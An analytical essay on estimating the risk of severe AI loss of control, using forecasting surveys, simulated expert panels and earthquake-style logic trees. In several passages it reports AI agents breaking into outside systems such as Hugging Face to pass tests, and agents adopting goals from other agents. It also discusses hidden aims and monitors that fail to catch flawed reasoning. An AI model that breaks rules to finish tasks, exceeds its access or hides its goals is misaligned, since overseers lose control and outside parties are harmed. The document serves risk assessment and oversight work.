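The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, about once a month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

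The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08 percent and 1 percent. An estimate of AI risk therefore means little unless the question states how fast AI is assumed to improve.

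The LEAP and Delphi results are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62 percent chance of such an event gives a roughly 16 percent chance of one by 2031. The Delphi experts gave about the same probability to a catastrophe from misaligned AI alone, with a death threshold 20,000 times higher. LEAP's event should be much more likely, since it has more possible causes and requires far fewer deaths. The Delphi study also counted harm to democracy and privacy, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The rest probably comes from who answered and how the researchers framed the question.

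### From benchmark scores to dollars

SaferAI, a research organization, asks experts narrower questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate each quantity assuming that AI can solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. A simulation then combines their answers into an estimate of yearly loss. It uses one expert's answers at a time, so it never pairs one person's number of attacks with another's damage per attack.

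The method is meant to cover loss of control, but the team has so far tested it on cyberattacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 security experts to estimate AI's effect on ransomware under the IDEA protocol, and nine accepted. The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was a third of the figure for criminals without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

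An analyst could adapt the method to loss of control by replacing the number of attackers with the number of AI agents at work, and the number of attempts with how often an agent does something forbidden. The link to benchmarks would be weaker, though, because benchmarks measure what a model can do, and loss of control also depends on what it tends to do. OpenAI's agents went looking outside their test environment partly because they could not solve the tasks, so a low benchmark score would not have shown that they were safe.

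### Why the experts disagree

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants had incentives to persuade one another, and they exchanged millions of words over several months. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 percent.

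The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group's estimate moved much toward the other's.

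New evidence is unlikely to close this gap soon. The participants searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most, but they expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. Yet when the institute asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm over the next thousand years, the concerned group said 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how quickly AI could overturn human society and how well people would adapt.

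The wording of the question also affects the answers. When the institute asked the same two groups about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the concerned group answered 32 percent and the skeptics 1 percent. The concerned group's estimate was therefore 32 times the skeptics', compared with about 170 times on the original question. That question required extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, so someone who is certain that people will lose control to AI systems, but expects most people to survive, should give a low answer. The organizers had wanted a broader definition but could not find one that a judge could apply.

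The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others estimated the probability that an inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. A regulator that based a safety requirement on either estimate could double or halve that estimate by rewording the question.

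Survey organizers can also misread their own questions. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal pointed out that the institute had reported a probability of rapid AI progress that nobody had given, because the survey had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

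### Forecasts that reality has settled

Some questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate. The participants with the best short-term records were also no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so short-term accuracy could not show whose long-term estimate to trust.

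LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. About a year later, in September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the one on fluid flow.

LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a global catastrophe several times more likely. Panelists who were surprised by the 2026 results should therefore probably raise their estimates of the risk, although faster progress than expected does not prove that the experts also underestimated the harm.

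A question's wording can also exclude the kind of event it was meant to cover. LEAP's 2026 survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Questions about loss of control will have a similar problem unless the people writing them decide in advance how to treat an incident that staff could have stopped but noticed too late.

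### AI systems as panelists

Some researchers now fill panels with language models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and put them through a Delphi process.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked the simulated panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average. The predictions became much worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were relying on what they knew about particular agents. The models' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score between 39 and 80 percent of the time, depending on the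 benchmark.

The simulated experts' estimates are often close to those of human experts. On one set of questions about malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. In SaferAI's ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability estimates were on average within 6 percent of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study with other models and also found the largest disagreements on quantities. The two studies are not independent, because both use the same nine people's answers and Fritz worked on both.

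Five simulated experts provide less information than five human experts. In the ransomware study, giving copies of the same model different expert backgrounds changed the first-round estimates by only 2.4 points, and the difference shrank to 0.5 after the copies saw one another's answers. Switching to another model changed the estimates by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterward. An assessor who treated agreement among the five copies as a sign of certainty would be misled.

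A major advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can rerun them. According to the ransomware briefing, 30 percent of victims pay, and their payments average $550,000. When asked about the size of a payment, most of the simulated experts started from about $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. A regulator could use simulated experts to find ambiguous questions before asking busy human experts.

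Letting AI models supply the estimates is harder to justify, because they would be helping to assess themselves. A developer has a financial interest in how its model answers questions about the model's safety, and a model that was concealing harmful goals would have a motive to give low numbers. An honest model could also be wrong if it shares a blind spot with the system it is judging. Anthropic found that its monitors would have accepted the same mistaken reasoning that led Claude Mythos 5 to attack. The comparisons with human experts don't settle this objection, because the security questions were about criminals who use AI, not about what AI systems do on their own.

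Using models from several developers would help. In the benchmark test, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as the two leading American models. But developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their models may share errors. For loss of control, it seems best to use simulated experts to test questions and suggest missing arguments, but give their numbers no weight in the final estimate.

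### A panel on loss of control

The tournament results show that the choice of panelists can change the answer about tenfold before anyone discusses evidence. A loss-of-control panel should therefore deliberately mix backgrounds. A panel of ten might include people who test AI agents, security specialists who respond to break-ins, reliability engineers, insurance analysts who model large losses, and several forecasters with good public records. An outside body should choose the panelists, include both people who are worried about AI risk and people who are skeptical of it, and publish each group's estimates as well as the combined one.

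Employees of AI developers should take part only as proponents, since many own shares whose value could depend on the result. They would present the logs, explain the safeguards, argue for their company's estimate and answer hostile questions, then leave before the evaluators write anything down. Evaluators should own no stake in an AI developer and agree not to work for one for a set period afterward. People who campaign for stricter rules also have an interest in the result, so they should argue their case but not serve as evaluators.

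Touzet and colleagues outline a different arrangement, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and a regulator compares the result with a fixed limit. This would be cheaper because developers already have the data. But auditors who start from the developer's estimate may anchor on it, which they can avoid by recording their own estimates first.

The main question needs a definition that a judge could apply, such as "How many times in the next 12 months will an AI system's own actions cause at least $1 billion of damage before people stop it?" The briefing should state which models and safeguards evaluators should assume, and how fast AI is improving. Evaluators should also estimate each step separately, including how often agents break into outside systems and what share of those break-ins cause that much damage. If the product of someone's step estimates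 differs greatly from their overall estimate, they should explain the difference or revise an estimate.

Several near-term questions could serve as seed questions for the panel:

| Question | When the answer arrives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many break-ins by their own agents will developers disclose in the next six months? | After six months | How often incidents begin |
| In how many of 100 reruns will a new model continue an attack once it has evidence that the target is real? | When testers finish | Model behavior |
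| In the next disclosed break-in, how long will staff take to notice? | At disclosure | Detection |
| How much will the costliest software failure of the coming year cost? | After a year | How losses spread |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by METR. These forecasts are easy to score, but they test knowledge of AI's capabilities more than of the harm it causes.

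Waiting to check predictions is a problem when models change every few months. To avoid the wait, each developer could give the regulator a quarter's incident records that no evaluator has seen. The evaluators would predict what the records contain, and the regulator would open them the same day to check. Developers' employees might already know what the records contain, which is another reason not to use them as evaluators.

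Some of the evidence will be confidential. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, called for tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Evaluators and peer reviewers could read full logs at a secure site, while the public would get the questions, estimates and reasons without details that would help an attacker. The evaluators should estimate the risk from public evidence, then again after reading the confidential evidence, and the panel should publish both estimates. If the second estimate were ten times lower, outsiders would know how much of the result depended on evidence they couldn't check. The regulator, not the developer, should choose which logs the panel sees.

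A panel's judgments about an event that has never occurred are easier to defend if the panel divides the event into steps, because people have experience of agents that break out of tests, slow responses to break-ins and software failures that spread. A panel that judges the event as a whole is more open to the objection that nobody is an expert on something that has never happened. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that AI resists prediction.

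This objection remains strong against the last step, estimating how often a serious break-in causes $1 billion of damage. Suppose the evaluators expect 10 to 40 serious break-ins a year and think that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 of them will cause that much damage. The annual frequency of severe loss of control then lies between 0.0001 and 0.4, a 4,000-fold range. The number of break-ins accounts for a factor of four, and the last step accounts for the other factor of 1,000. Good scores on the near-term questions would do little to narrow the range for the last step, since short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not predict long-term beliefs. The panel should publish its estimate for the last step separately and warn that no track record supports it, so that the regulator can see how much of the final figure depends on it.

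## Combining competing models in a logic tree

Two experts who estimate very different frequencies for severe loss of control may disagree about how AI agents fail, how losses spread or whether safeguards will last. Averaging their final numbers doesn't show where they disagree. Earthquake engineers map such disagreements with a *logic tree*, a branching diagram of alternative models and values, each weighted by how strongly the assessors believe it. Kulkarni, Youngs and Coppersmith introduced the method to hazard analysis at a 1984 conference, and it is now standard.

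People who study catastrophic AI risk rarely combine competing models this way. Jackson and colleagues report that specialists dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers that go into them. Specialists usually express this disagreement by describing several scenarios without assigning them explicit probabilities.

### Nodes, branches and weights

Each point of uncertainty in the tree is a *node*. It has one branch for each credible model or value, and the branches' weights add up to one. Bommer and Verdon give an example from the European hazard model, which has a node for the largest natural earthquake possible in the zone around the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. Its three branches are magnitude 6.3 with a weight of 0.5, magnitude 6.6 with 0.4, and magnitude 6.9 with 0.1.

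An *end branch* is a complete path through the tree, with one choice at every node. The analyst runs the whole hazard calculation for each path and multiplies the weights along it to get the path's weight. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva drew a small tree for two Italian cities. It had five models of how often earthquakes occur and three ground-motion models, which made 15 end branches. One path combined an earthquake model weighted 0.3 with a ground-motion model weighted 0.5, so its weight was 0.15.

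The number of paths through a logic tree multiplies with each added node, so ten nodes with three branches each produce 59,049 paths. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a hazard program, advises following every path only when there are at most a few tens of them. For larger trees, the program samples paths at random, choosing each branch in proportion to its weight.

An analyst can also vary one branch or weight and see how much the result changes. The University of South Florida's *Forecasting lava flows with a logic tree* recommends doing this to decide where to spend research time and money.

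### Rules for drawing the tree

Only epistemic uncertainty belongs on the branches. If a player doesn't know whether a die is loaded, "fair" and "loaded" are branches, but the six faces are outcomes of chance and stay inside the calculation for each branch. Giving each face its own branch would leave the average unchanged but make the spread look like something research could narrow. For AI, whether a break-in hits a bank or a hobbyist's website is a matter of chance. The rate at which incidents become rarer as they get costlier is unknown, so it belongs on the branches.

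The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how detailed the model is. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026) point out that, strictly speaking, the distinction is meaningful only relative to a model. For example, whether an agent attacks in a given test run may look random until someone discovers that it depends on the wording of the task.

The branches at a node must also be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, trace most of the pitfalls of logic trees to this rule, because they doubt that analysts can satisfy it in practice.

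Overlap is harder to spot between models than between numerical values, because models with different equations can be nearly the same. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, note that the rule's two requirements conflict, since adding models makes the tree more complete but also makes overlap more likely. Suppose three teams use the same incident database to estimate how AI losses scale, and a fourth uses insurance claims. Giving each team a weight of 0.25 would put 75 percent of the weight on one database.

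Covering every possibility can mean including every possible value or model, or only those that specialists have seriously proposed. Zanetti and colleagues find the first reading more natural for numerical values and the second for models. The second reading offers little protection in AI, where hardly anyone has proposed a quantitative model of severe loss of control. Even in seismology, according to NRC, a team will very rarely find existing models sufficient for its site, so it should plan time to build new ones. NRC warns in the same guidance that experts who consider only published models may produce too narrow a range.

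The branches of a logic tree can differ and still all share one assumption. Bommer and Verdon imagine a region whose largest known earthquake had a magnitude of 5.0, and a tree whose branches put the maximum possible magnitude at 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2. Every branch allows earthquakes far larger than any on record, although the region may be unable to produce one. Bommer and Verdon would start the branches just above 5.0. A logic tree for AI failures has the same fault if severe loss of control is possible on every branch, because the analyst has then assumed the answer to the main question, which is whether such a loss is possible at all.

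Finally, if the answer at one node changes what is believable at the next, the analyst must set the next node's weights separately for each branch leading to it. OpenQuake allows this by attaching a set of branches to chosen earlier ones. Livermore's reactor study drew the constants a and b separately, without accounting for the link between them, and generated earthquake rates that no expert believed. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk also tend to overlook dependencies between events.

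Analysts can get different answers from the same tree, depending on what they average. Suppose two equally weighted models put the shaking expected once in 10,000 years at 0.2 g and 0.6 g. Averaging the shaking gives 0.4 g. Analysts could instead average the models' frequencies at each level of shaking and find the level where that average is once in 10,000 years. If each doubling of the shaking makes it eight times rarer, this method gives about 0.48 g, because the more pessimistic model accounts for nearly all of the combined frequency. Bommer and Scherbaum suggest that averaging the shaking may be more rational, given how engineers use the results. An AI regulator that asks how often losses exceed $1 billion has fixed the size of the loss, so it averages frequencies. It would have to choose between the two methods if it asked what loss to expect once in 10,000 years.

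### Whether a weight is a probability

Specialists have argued for two decades about what the weights mean. The *Glossary of Key Terms* from a study of ground motion in the central and eastern United States defines a weight as a judgment that a model is the correct one. Few seismologists think any model is literally correct, so some specialists define the weight as the probability that a model is the one that should be used.

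Musson (2012), in *On the Nature of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment*, defines a branch's weight as the probability that its model is better than the others considered. Only one model can be the best, and one of them must be, so the branches are mutually exclusive and exhaustive by definition. This solves the logical problem, but if every model in the tree is poor, the best one is poor too.

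Marzocchi and colleagues reject the probability reading and explain why with coins. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 40 and 30 percent of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70, 70 and 80 percent of the time. Someone picks one of the boys at random, and he picks one of his coins at random. The chance of heads is

¼(0.4 + 0.3) + ⅙(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.54

If the boys choose again before every toss, about 54 percent of a long series will be heads. If the same unknown boy keeps tossing the same unknown coin, the long-run share will instead be 30, 40, 70 or 80 percent. A hazard study resembles the second case, because the underlying process does not switch between models from year to year. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the average over a logic tree is not the true hazard. In their view, the tree is only a convenient way to generate a range of plausible models, and its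 weights have no specific meaning as probabilities.

Their conclusion seems to go too far. A person betting on the next toss should still use 54 percent, even if the coin never changes, and a regulator also has to act before it learns which model is right. The average is misleading when the question involves repeated events. The chance of two heads in a row is about 29 percent if a coin is chosen again before each toss, but 33 percent if the same unknown coin is tossed twice, because a first head is evidence that the coin is one of Tom's. Severe AI failures would cluster in the same way, because the first would be evidence that the more pessimistic branches were right.

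How literally to take a weight also depends on the node. Whether present AI systems can cause a severe loss of control has a yes or no answer that someone could bet on. But nobody believes that each tenfold rise in damage makes incidents exactly 30 times rarer. A branch with that value represents a range of values, from perhaps 17 to 55. Bommer (2012) wrote that the branches and weights together must represent the underlying continuous distribution.

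### Ensembles and model averaging

The alternative that Marzocchi and colleagues propose is *ensemble modeling*. They treat the results of the end branches as a sample, like the heights of 15 people from a crowd, and estimate the distribution that the sample came from. For the probability of exceeding a given level of shaking, they usually fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If the end branches have a weighted mean μ and variance σ², the curve's two parameters are

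α = μ[μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1] and β = (1 − μ)[μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1]

The fitted curve fills the gaps between the branches and extends beyond them. Marzocchi and colleagues calculate that with 15 branches, the true value has about a 13 percent chance of lying outside the range of the branches' results. The continuous curve also makes it easier to test a hazard study against later records.

Fitting the curve still takes judgment. A statewide earthquake model for California produced 7,200 results for each of two cities. The results for Los Angeles formed a single hump that matched a Beta distribution very well. Those for Redding, in the north of the state, formed two humps with a gap between them. The analyst has to decide whether the gap is real or appears only because the models cover two extremes and nothing in between. The same question would arise for an AI tree with a branch on which severe loss of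 control is impossible, because some of the weight would be at exactly zero and the rest well above it.

*Bayesian model averaging* updates the weights using new data. The analyst multiplies each model's starting weight by the probability of the observed data under that model, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose the share of AI incidents costing at least $1 million that also cost at least $10 million is 1 in 10 under one model, 1 in 30 under a second and 1 in 100 under a third, with starting weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Investigators then collect data on 40 incidents costing at least $1 million, four of which cost at least $10 million. The probability of this result is about 21 percent under the first model, 3.3 percent under the second and 0.06 percent under the third, so the new weights are 0.82, 0.18 and 0.003.

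Forty incidents would therefore nearly eliminate one of the models, but they would not show whether the same ratio holds all the way to $1 billion. The weights for that step would therefore stay close to their starting values.

Averaging also hides disagreement. Marzocchi and Montanari observe that someone given a 15 percent chance of a disaster cannot tell whether the models agree or whether the figure is the average of wildly different answers. They think a single averaged forecast is legitimate only when the models give similar answers. Models of severe loss of control of AI are far from doing so, so a study should publish every end branch with its weight, even if it also reports an average.

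### Rival accounts of severe loss of control

An assessor drawing a logic tree for AI first has to list the ways a system could do $1 billion of damage before people stop it. There are four accounts to consider, and the incidents of 2026 are more relevant to some than to others.

The best-documented account is *task-driven rule-breaking*, in which an agent breaks rules to help it finish an assigned job. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score, and Anthropic found no agent goals beyond the exercise in its own cases. These incidents show that the mechanism is real, but they are weaker evidence about billion-dollar losses, because an agent working toward a test score has no obvious reason to continue once the test is over. Evidence of agents that keep going after staff try to stop them, or that do expensive damage during ordinary work, should raise this account's weight.

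A system with *persistent hidden aims* would pursue the same objective from one task to the next and conceal it. No developer disclosed such a case in 2026, but that is only weak evidence against the account, because a system that hid its aims successfully would cause few small incidents. An assessor should give more weight to tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work, and to any sign that a model pursues the same objective across unrelated tasks.

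*Interaction among many agents* could cause harm that no single agent would cause alone. In July, some of OpenAI's agents adopted goals from others on their shared message board. But Claude models broke into outside systems without coordination, so a break-in does not require a group. Testers could measure the effect of interaction directly by giving the same tasks to isolated agents and to connected ones.

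The remaining possibility is that severe loss of control *cannot happen with present systems*, because people would always stop the agents in time or the damage would stay below $1 billion. Nothing disclosed so far contradicts this. But OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, and the 2024 CrowdStrike failure caused more than $1 billion in losses even though the company quickly withdrew the faulty update.

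Putting these accounts on four branches of one node would break the rule that branches exclude one another, because the July incident involved both rule-breaking and interaction. Suppose rule-breaking causes severe events at a rate of 0.001 a year and interaction causes others at 0.002. If both mechanisms operate, the total rate is 0.003. An analyst who gave each its own branch with a weight of 0.5 would get an average of 0.0015, half the correct rate.

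Seismologists avoid this by treating each fault as a separate source, with its own node for whether it is active, and adding the sources' earthquake frequencies. For a possible nuclear site on the South African coast, Bommer, Coppersmith and colleagues (2015) identified five faults that might be capable of producing earthquakes. An AI tree could likewise have a separate node for whether each of the three mechanisms can cause a severe event. If assessors gave "yes" weights of 0.5 for rule-breaking, 0.15 for hidden aims and 0.3 for interaction, and treated the answers as independent, the weight on "none" would be 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.7, or about 0.3. The answers are probably related, because all three mechanisms depend on whether people can stop an agent in time. In that case, the weight on "none" should be higher.

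### A worked tree

All the numbers in the following tree are invented to show the method. The tree starts from four AI incidents a year, each costing about $1 million, and estimates how often losses exceed $1 billion.

Node A splits on whether severe loss of control is possible with present systems. "Impossible" gets a weight of 0.3 and "possible" gets 0.7. The "impossible" branch ends there with a frequency of zero.

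Node B is the rate at which incidents become rarer as damage rises. On its three branches, incidents become 10, 30 or 100 times rarer with each tenfold rise in damage, and the branches have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In the Gutenberg–Richter law, these values correspond to b of 1, about 1.5 and 2. Nobody has measured b for AI incidents, so the analyst has little basis for favouring any of the three. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold steps, so the analyst divides the frequency by the chosen value three times. With a value of 30 and a frequency of 4 a year at $1 million, the frequency at $1 billion is 4 ÷ 30 ÷ 30 ÷ 30, or about 0.00015 a year.

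Node C has two branches, each with a weight of 0.5: as systems improve, safeguards either hold or weaken, which raises the rate fivefold. OpenAI's test results with its public product's safeguards favor the first branch, but the ease with which its agents got around a repaired service in July favors the second.

| Node A | Node B | Node C | Frequency per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | – | – | 0 | 0.3 |
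| Possible | 100 times rarer | Hold | 4 ÷ 100³ = 0.000004 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 |
| Possible | 100 times rarer | Weaken | 5 × 4 ÷ 100³ = 0.00002 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 |
| Possible | 30 times rarer | Hold | 4 ÷ 30³ ≈ 0.00015 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14 |
| Possible | 30 times rarer | Weaken | 5 × 4 ÷ 30³ ≈ 0.00074 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14 |
| Possible | 10 times rarer | Hold | 4 ÷ 10³ = 0.004 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 |
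| Possible | 10 times rarer | Weaken | 5 × 4 ÷ 10³ = 0.02 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 |

The weights add up to one. The nonzero frequencies range from once in 250,000 years to once in 50 years, a factor of 5,000, and the weighted average is about 0.0026 a year.

The average is most sensitive to the weights at node B. If the assessors move 0.2 of the weight there from the tenfold branch to the hundredfold branch, the average falls to about 0.001. Moving 0.2 at node A from "possible" to "impossible" lowers it only to about 0.0019, and moving 0.2 at node C from "weaken" to "hold" has nearly the same effect as the change at node A. A regulator with money for one study should therefore spend it on finding out what medium-sized incidents cost and how common they are.

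A reviewer should also catch that the tree treats nodes B and C as independent, although weak safeguards would probably make incidents more frequent and let them spread further. Suppose the weight on "weaken" were 0.8 on the tenfold branch, 0.5 on the thirtyfold branch and 0.2 on the hundredfold branch. The overall weight on "weaken" would still be 0.5, but the average frequency would rise by almost 40 percent.

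Nodes A and B overlap too. An assessor who thinks that severe loss of control practically never happens could express this by choosing "impossible" at node A or by favoring the hundredfold branch at node B. Doing both would count the same opinion twice. "Impossible" is also a stronger claim than most skeptics would make. They could replace the zero with one in a million, which would add only 0.0000003 to the average.

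Node C has no branch for improved safeguards, which repeats the one-sidedness that Bommer and Verdon criticized in their earthquake example. Moving half of the weight on "hold" to a new branch, where better safeguards cut the rate to a fifth, would lower the average by only about 7 percent. But a developer that had just spent heavily on safeguards would be right to object if the branch were left out.

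### The branch nobody thought of

The weights at a node add up to one even when the list of branches is incomplete. Any possibility the assessors left out therefore has a weight of zero, although nobody chose or defended that number. A large tree can make this harder to notice, because thousands of end branches look thorough even if they all share the same mistake.

Gas production at Groningen has caused earthquakes for decades, and the Dutch risk model for them has a logic tree covering six uncertain inputs. In *Does the Logic Tree Hide the Forest?*, Aben and colleagues (2023) looked for what the tree might have missed by varying 19 settings of the model one at a time and recalculating the average risk to people across all the buildings in the area. Most of the changes raised the risk, several by more than 40 percent, the threshold they had set for a significant effect. These included a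 different measure of underground stress and different assumptions about how easily unreinforced masonry fails. The Groningen team had a working model and a record of real earthquakes to calibrate it against. AI assessors have much less to go on, and Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can clearly specify and bound the ways advanced AI systems fail the way engineers can for a reactor.

The worked tree has an omission of this kind that is easy to miss. Node A allows for hidden aims, since "possible" covers any mechanism. But on every "possible" branch, the analyst derives the frequency of severe events from the number of small ones. That relationship would not hold for a system that concealed its aims until it could do great damage, so no branch represents such a system. Suppose assessors added a branch for it with a weight of 0.05 and an annual frequency of 0.05, and scaled the other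 weights down to make room. The average frequency would nearly double, from 0.0026 to 0.005.

The tree also has no node for the base rate. The rate is fixed at four incidents a year, although developers find more incidents whenever they search harder. If they had found only half of the incidents that occurred, every frequency in the tree would double.

Ensemble modeling allows for some chance that the true frequency lies outside the range of the tree's branches. A Beta distribution fitted to the seven end branches gives about a 3 percent chance that the true frequency is above 0.02, the highest value in the tree. That 3 percent comes from the shape of the curve, not from evidence about AI. Marzocchi and Montanari call a true frequency outside the whole fitted distribution an *ontological error*, and they can detect one only by comparing the forecast with observations.

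Assessors can use a stress test outside the tree to account for unknown mechanisms. They ask what weight and frequency such a mechanism would need to change the regulator's decision, then judge whether they could rule it out. In the worked tree, a weight of 0.01 and a frequency of 0.26 per year, or about one event every four years, would be enough to double the average. This is better than adding a branch labeled "other". That branch would acknowledge that the tree may be incomplete, but no model would support its frequency, and NRC allows only defensible models and values in the tree.

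Separate teams could also draw trees independently. Comparing the nodes, not just the final numbers, would show what each team had overlooked. A single team is more likely to miss a gap if one specialist handles safeguards, another handles losses and nobody is responsible for what neither covers. Zanetti and colleagues call a model built this way "no one's model". To prevent this, NRC expects every team member to review, understand and endorse the whole model.

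## Reporting the range of uncertainty

The worked tree ended in seven branches, with annual frequencies of severe loss of control ranging from zero to 0.02. Most readers of a hazard study will remember only one number, so their impression of the danger may differ more than a hundredfold depending on which number the analyst puts first.

### Four summaries of one tree

To find a percentile, the analyst orders the end branches from lowest frequency to highest and adds their weights until the total reaches that percentile. In the worked tree, the "impossible" branch has a weight of 0.3, and the next two branches bring the total to 0.51. The median is therefore the frequency on the third branch, 0.00002 a year.

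| Summary | Annual frequency | One event in about |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.00002 | 50,000 years |
| Mean | 0.0026 | 380 years |
| 84th percentile | 0.004 | 250 years |
| 95th percentile | 0.02 | 50 years |

The mean is about 130 times the median, and about 79 percent of it comes from one end branch. On that branch, incidents become only ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in damage, and safeguards weaken. The branch has a weight of 0.105 and a frequency of 0.02, so it adds 0.0021 to the mean. If the assessors deleted it and scaled up the other weights, the mean would fall to about 0.0006.

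A gap this large means the assessors think severe loss of control is probably very rare but take seriously one account on which it is fairly common. The reader should then ask whether that account deserves its weight. A reader who saw only the mean would not know to ask this. The mean is 0.0026, but no end branch has that frequency, and possibly nobody on the panel believes it.

The median has a different weakness, which is that a small change in the weights can move it a lot in a tree this small. If the assessors cut the weight on "impossible" from 0.3 to 0.28, the median would rise more than sevenfold, to 0.00015, while the mean would rise by only 3 percent. Larger trees have smaller gaps between branches, so their percentiles usually move more smoothly.

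### Mean or percentile

In 2005, earthquake engineers debated in the journal *Earthquake Spectra* which summary of the range of hazard estimates should govern design. In *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected to relying on the mean. At the very low annual frequencies of shaking that matter for nuclear sites, a few extreme models increasingly control the mean and push it to higher percentiles. They wanted decision-makers to choose a percentile based on how confident they need to be. An engineer who designs to the 84th percentile knows that models carrying 84 percent of the weight put the hazard no higher than that.

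Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, arguing mainly from decision theory that someone weighing the cost of protection against expected losses needs the expected frequency, which is the mean. For example, if each severe event costs $1 billion, the worked tree's mean implies an expected loss of $2.6 million a year, and a safeguard that halves the frequency is worth $1.3 million a year. Using the median, the same safeguard would seem to be worth only $10,000 a year, and a regulator that relied on medians would reject nearly every safeguard against rare disasters.

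Means can also be added across developers, which generally does not work for medians. Suppose the worked tree applies to each of ten developers, and the uncertainty about each is independent of the uncertainty about the others. Their means add up to 0.026 and their medians to 0.0002. But there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of the ten is on the branch with a frequency of 0.02, so the median for the whole industry is at least 0.02, a hundred times the sum of the medians.

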